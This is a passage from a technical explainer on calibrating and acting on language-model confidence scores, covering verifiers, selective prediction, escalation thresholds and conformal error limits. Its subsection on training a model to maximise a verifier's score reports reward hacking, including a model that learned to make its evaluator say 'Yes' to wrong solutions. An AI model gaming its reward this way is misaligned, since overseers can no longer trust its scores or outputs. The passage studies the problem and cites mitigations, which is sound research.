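H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. For example, if a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88. The model's accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 either way.

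Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. However, the models had learned different things in different subjects. For Qwen3.5-9B, these were the correlations of the trained confidence:

| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
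| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the training data included harder multiplications and easy additions. The medical test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, none of which were training topics.

Testing the models on other subjects supported this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well in arithmetic, but in science and medicine their confidence followed consistency. When models were trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency in every subject, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training data.

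The models also learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned to predict their accuracy later, and only for the training questions and similar ones. With the probe in the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency, but most of its advantage in predicting accuracy in arithmetic disappeared. The consistency signal therefore doesn't simply come from the final layer, where the model's answer probabilities are almost directly available.

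This matters most for errors that a model makes every time. In medicine, the trained confidence was far too high on many questions where Qwen3.5-9B kept picking the same wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's true accuracy was often close to zero. A score that follows consistency misses such errors, just as agreement between samples does. More training on distant subjects is unlikely to help, but training on labelled questions from the subject itself can lower the model's confidence to reflect its poor accuracy there.

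When a model is wrong, it isn't rare for all its repeated samples to give the same wrong answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to two models. The samples were unanimous in 4 of one model's 9 errors and 2 of the other's 8. In the same small test, though, the confidence the models stated, without being trained to do so, had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement between samples, so stated confidence can evidently contain information that agreement doesn't.

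Yax and colleagues' result may not fully apply to reasoning models. A model that reasons first can sometimes find its mistake and take it into account when it states its confidence after the answer. But the result fits the RLCR and CALIBER experiments, where calibration was excellent near the training data and worst on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that a model can seldom recover by reasoning. None of those experiments measured consistency separately, so they don't test this explanation.

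### Compared with a separate verifier

A model that states its own confidence needs no second model. On HotpotQA, RLCR's responses averaged 249 tokens, or 113 if the model skipped the analysis, compared with 92 for ordinary training. The separate verifier required training and running another model of the same size. But each new answering model needs its own reinforcement learning, while Xiao and colleagues found that a shared verifier can score a new model's answers immediately.

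The verifier was also clearly better at ranking answers in mathematics (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). Damani and colleagues matched the verifier in mathematics with a version of RLCR that first learned to write better analyses from examples by DeepSeek-R1, but that version's accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, mostly because it put stray numbers in its answers. Outside the training domain, plain RLCR ranked answers better than the verifier in both experiments.

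Only someone who can change a model's weights can train it to state calibrated confidence. Anyone who can read the model's answers can then use the stated confidence, even if the developer hides the reasoning trace. Customers can train a separate verifier without the developer's help, but they need labelled answers and as much of the trace as they can get.

Like the untrained models that judged their own answers, a model trained to state its confidence may base both its answer and its score on the same false belief. A verifier built from a different model avoids this problem if it doesn't share that belief. A verifier built from the same base model, like the one Damani and colleagues tested, is more likely to share it.

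## When is a confidence score good enough to act on?

A confidence score is worth acting on if accepting the high-scoring answers and checking the rest works better than treating every answer alike. Whether it does depends on the score, the harm errors cause, the effort checking takes, and whether new questions resemble those used to test the score.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Selective prediction means accepting an answer only if its score reaches a threshold. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, define the two quantities that matter:

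coverage = accepted answers / all answers

selective risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks answers well, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Verifier B from the first section gave 60 answers a score of 0.9, and 54 of them were right. It gave the other 40 a score of 0.4, and 16 of those were right. Accepting every answer gives 100% coverage and 30% risk, while a threshold of 0.5 gives 60% coverage and 10% risk. Judge A gave every answer the same score, so its user can only accept all of them, at 30% risk, or none.

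The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number. It is the average of the error rates among the top-scored answer, the top two and so on, up to the full set. If five answers, sorted from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is 0.20. Putting both wrong answers last would lower it to 0.13, the minimum for these five answers. This minimum depends on how many answers are wrong, so AURC values are comparable only between scores for the same answers.

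Luo and colleagues point out that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good risk-coverage curve, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. They therefore train models to state confidence using a reward based on AURC. The reward depends only on how an answer's confidence ranks within a batch. They report a better trade-off between risk and coverage than with RLCR, the calibration reward described in the previous section. But their reward does not train the model to state true probabilities, so its scores would need recalibration before anyone could use them as probabilities.

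A better score can add a lot of coverage. At a risk of 5%, Xiao and colleagues' verifier, trained on labelled answers from eight models, allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own "yes" probabilities and 10.8% more than a verifier trained on a single model's answers. These are probably percentage points, although the paper's wording would also fit a relative increase. If they are points, the first gain would let a user with 1,000 answers accept 300 more at the same error rate.

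### The break-even threshold

Where should the threshold be? Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs C, that a human review costs R, and that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and reviewing it costs R. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − p)C ≤ R, or p ≥ 1 − R/C.

With a review cost of $10 and an error cost of $50, the threshold is 0.8. For the 100 answers in the first section, the costs are as follows:

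| Score used | Answers accepted | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (0.9 for all) | 100 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Judge A, recalibrated (0.7 for all) | 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Verifier B | 60 | $300 | $400 | $700 |

Judge A's overconfidence costs $500 because it puts every answer above the threshold. Verifier B's better ranking saves another $300. Calibration matters here because the formula compares the score directly with a price.

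Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewed answer still has a probability e of being wrong, review costs R + eC on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − e − R/C. With e = 0.05 and R/C = 0.2, the threshold is 0.75.

The threshold applies to the least certain answer still worth accepting, so the average error rate among accepted answers is usually lower than 1 minus the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 gives an error rate of 10%, not 20%.

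### Escalating doubtful cases to a stronger judge

The reviewer can also be a stronger model. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, the commercial judge that returns only probabilities. JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. JEV's maker has not published how it trained the model, so the results show how useful a score can be, but not whether training on labelled examples produces better scores than prompting.

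The main test had 4,850 judgments: pairs of responses from RewardBench, harder pairs from JudgeBench, and short answers from HaluEval that the judge checked against supplied evidence. JEV's confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict. JEV was right on 97.8% of the 2,332 items where its confidence was 1, and on 55.1% of the 214 items where its confidence was below 0.6. The AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.73 on JudgeBench.

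Some of the errors at full confidence may be mistakes in the benchmark. A member of the team re-examined 26 HaluEval answers where JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with the official label, and in 24 cases the evidence did not support that label.

Li and colleagues then used JEV's verdict when its confidence reached a threshold, and GPT-6's verdict otherwise. For the first two rows of the table, they fixed the threshold at 0.9 using 96 separate pairs. The last row shows a live test on two new sets of hard questions, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, each chosen using 100 labelled pairs.

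| Test | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New questions, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Combining JEV with GPT-6 can be more accurate than using GPT-6 alone because JEV sometimes gives correct answers with high confidence to questions GPT-6 gets wrong. When JEV was weak, the method kept GPT-6's accuracy but saved less money, as it should if the confidence score is useful.

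### Where JEV is confidently wrong

Escalation fails when the first judge makes an error with high confidence. In another test by Li and colleagues, JEV's verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong 7.9% of the time when the wrong response was more elaborately written than the right one, and 1.5% of the time when the right response was more elaborate. On general prose with no reference, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but only 53.5% of its verdicts matched the human labels. Its AUROC there was 0.498, so no confidence threshold would help.

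Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested JEV on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Both researchers work for a company that offers claim verification and pays to use JEV and GPT-6, but neither model's maker took part in the study. JEV's probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.099. The gap between predicted and actual rates was largest for claims that JEV gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% of which were supported. That group contained only about 50 claims, so the exact figure is uncertain.

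In the paper, JEV's probability separated supported claims from unsupported ones with an AUROC of 0.868, but its confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.722. The lower figure matters for deciding which verdicts to accept.

Overall accuracy also didn't show how JEV's errors differed from GPT-6's. The two had nearly the same balanced accuracy (73.3% and 73.8%), which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, but JEV approved more of the unsupported claims (23.2% versus 14.1%). Accepting only JEV's most confident 35% of verdicts reduced its approval rate for unsupported claims to 2.1%.

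Escalation helped less here than in Li and colleagues' tests. Sending about 30% of claims to GPT-6 gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1% at a third of GPT-6's cost, but sending a similar share chosen at random did about as well, within sampling error. One reason is that GPT-6 was hardly more accurate than JEV on these claims, so escalating to it could not add much on average. Both judges were also wrong on the same 66 claims, three times as many as if their errors were independent, and escalation cannot correct those errors.

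### A guaranteed limit on errors

A threshold that gave 5% errors in a test might have done so by luck. Conformal methods account for this by using labelled examples to choose a threshold with a mathematical limit on future errors. The limit holds even if the score is poor.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the idea to language models that judge whether an answer is true. For a given threshold, they count the accepted verdicts m in a labelled calibration set and the errors w among them. They then find the error rate U that satisfies

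P(w or fewer errors among m verdicts, if the true error rate is U) = 0.05.

If the true error rate were above U, so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The method accepts the threshold only if U is at or below the user's limit. With no errors in m accepted verdicts, the equation becomes (1 − U)^m = 0.05, so showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 accepted verdicts. With one error, it takes 93.

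The guarantee limits errors but does not ensure any level of coverage (the share of verdicts accepted), which depends on how well the score ranks verdicts. Badshah and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge its own answers, first from memory and then, if it was unsure, with web search results. They compared an untrained score, based on the probabilities of "True" and "False", with one from extra weights trained on labelled verdicts. The table gives the coverage.

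| Error limit | TriviaQA: untrained / trained | HotpotQA: untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| 10% | 63% / 70% | 4% / 44% |
| 15% | 91% / 94% | 49% / 76% |
| 20% | 100% / 100% | 74% / 95% |

Training mattered most on the harder multi-step questions of HotpotQA. At a limit of 5%, neither score was very useful, even with about 1,000 labelled examples for calibration.

The proof requires that the labelled examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same population. It also covers only a threshold fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues searched many pairs of thresholds on the calibration data. At the 20% error limit, their correction for this search reduced the untrained score's coverage on HotpotQA from 74% to 30%. The uncorrected thresholds kept average errors within the limit in all their tests. A user can avoid most of this loss of coverage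 by naming a few candidate thresholds beforehand. With five candidates, a simple correction replaces 0.05 with 0.01 in the equation, which raises the minimum number of flawless verdicts from 59 to 90.

Some conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that its error limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate can exceed the limit when the threshold comes from one particular set. The limit also applies to the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, rather than the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a system accepts only 20% of answers, a 5% limit allows a quarter of the accepted answers to be wrong.

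### When the questions change

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases come from a different population. Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the task, the answering model or the judge requires recalibration. Smaller changes may be harmless. When they repeated their web searches three months later, most of the ranked results had changed, but error rates stayed within the limits.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that when the questions change, the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted can exceed its limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new questions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. With a limit of 5% and a distance of 0.10, the share could reach at most 15%. Users can rarely measure the distance, so the formula is more useful for warning them of the risk than for correcting the limit.

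*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, and 14 of 16 runs missed the 10% target. The new datasets were so hard that meeting the target would have meant rejecting almost everything. With a milder change, such as news articles from a later period, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases, while a method that keeps adjusting its threshold missed it in one.

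Even reordering the same questions can make a method exceed its error limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical exam questions so that difficulty changed over time. On some of the sequences, two standard methods then exceeded a 20% error limit in all ten repetitions. The paper's own method, which is designed to stay within the limit at every point in the sequence, never exceeded it. A good result with one scoring model also doesn't guarantee a good result with another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that scores that had seemed robust to new data with one scoring model degraded with a different one.

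### Training a model to maximise the score

The answers also change if a developer trains a model to get high scores. Suppose a verifier gives 100 answers a score of 0.99 and 99 of them are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. The other answer is wrong but contains a phrase that wrongly raises its score. If training then rewards the model for high scores, the phrase becomes more common, because it brings the reward without solving the problem. Once there are 99 wrong answers with the phrase for every 99 right ones, only half of the answers scored 0.99 are right, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

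In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that solves small arithmetic puzzles. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and when it accepted about half of the answers, 98% of those were correct. But when they used the probe's score as the training reward, the model's accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points, depending on the starting model. The model had learned features of style that correlated with right answers in the probe's training data. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check prevented the collapse, since a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward.

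The same thing happens with verifiers that read text. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model on the scores of a deliberately weakened verifier. The weakened verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator answer "Yes" for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for as few as 1% of the questions stabilised training.

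Better verifiers delay the problem but don't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, and found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed more often with a reference panel of judges. Training with GPT-OSS-120B led to better results, but the model being trained still earned some credit throughout that the panel rejected.

Rewards such as RLCR's avoid this failure because they compare the stated confidence with the true answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers carries a mild form of the same risk, as it did with One-Token Verification.

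### Testing a score on one's own questions

Published results are a poor substitute for a test on the questions a system will actually face. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a random sample of real questions with the model's answers, and have someone label the answers without seeing the scores.
2. Split the sample by question, keeping all answers to a question together. Otherwise a trained verifier may meet a question it has already learned the answer to.
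3. Use one part to recalibrate the score and choose the threshold, and keep the other for a single final test. Do Rosario and Atef found that choosing and testing a threshold on the same claims overstated accuracy by 1.7 points.
4. Compute the AUROC, the Brier score, and the coverage and error rate at the chosen threshold. Report separately the kind of error that costs most, such as approving a false claim.
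5. Compute the same figures for simple alternatives on the same answers.

The simplest baseline for a confidence score is a constant equal to the model's success rate s, which has a Brier score of s(1 − s). A score that can't beat this after recalibration has no practical value for choosing among answers. Trace length is a harder baseline to beat, since it takes no extra computation and often ranks answers about as well as stated confidence does. If the system escalates doubtful answers, using the score to pick them should also beat escalating the same number at random.

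How many labels are enough depends on the purpose. For a threshold between a cheap judge and a strong one, Li and colleagues recommend about 100 labelled cases. For each case they compute d, which is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise. They then choose the threshold that escalates least while satisfying

average of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02,

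where n is the number of cases. This keeps even a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy within two points. In simulations with about 100 labels, the rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points about 5% of the time. Relying on the average alone did so in 40% to 50% of cases.

A hundred labels may be enough to set a cautious threshold but not to find the best one. Even with 495 claims, Do Rosario and Atef's procedure alternated between a threshold that escalated 17% of claims and one that escalated 65%. Measuring an error rate directly also takes more data. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error is about 2 points with 100 accepted answers and 1 point with 400. The number of wrong answers usually limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 labels include only about ten errors, and the estimate can easily be off by 0.1.

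Labelling has to continue after the system goes into use. Reviewing only low-scoring answers can't reveal whether confident errors have become more common, so reviewers also need to label a small random sample of the accepted answers. The score needs to be tested again when the model, judge or prompt changes, or when users ask a new kind of question.
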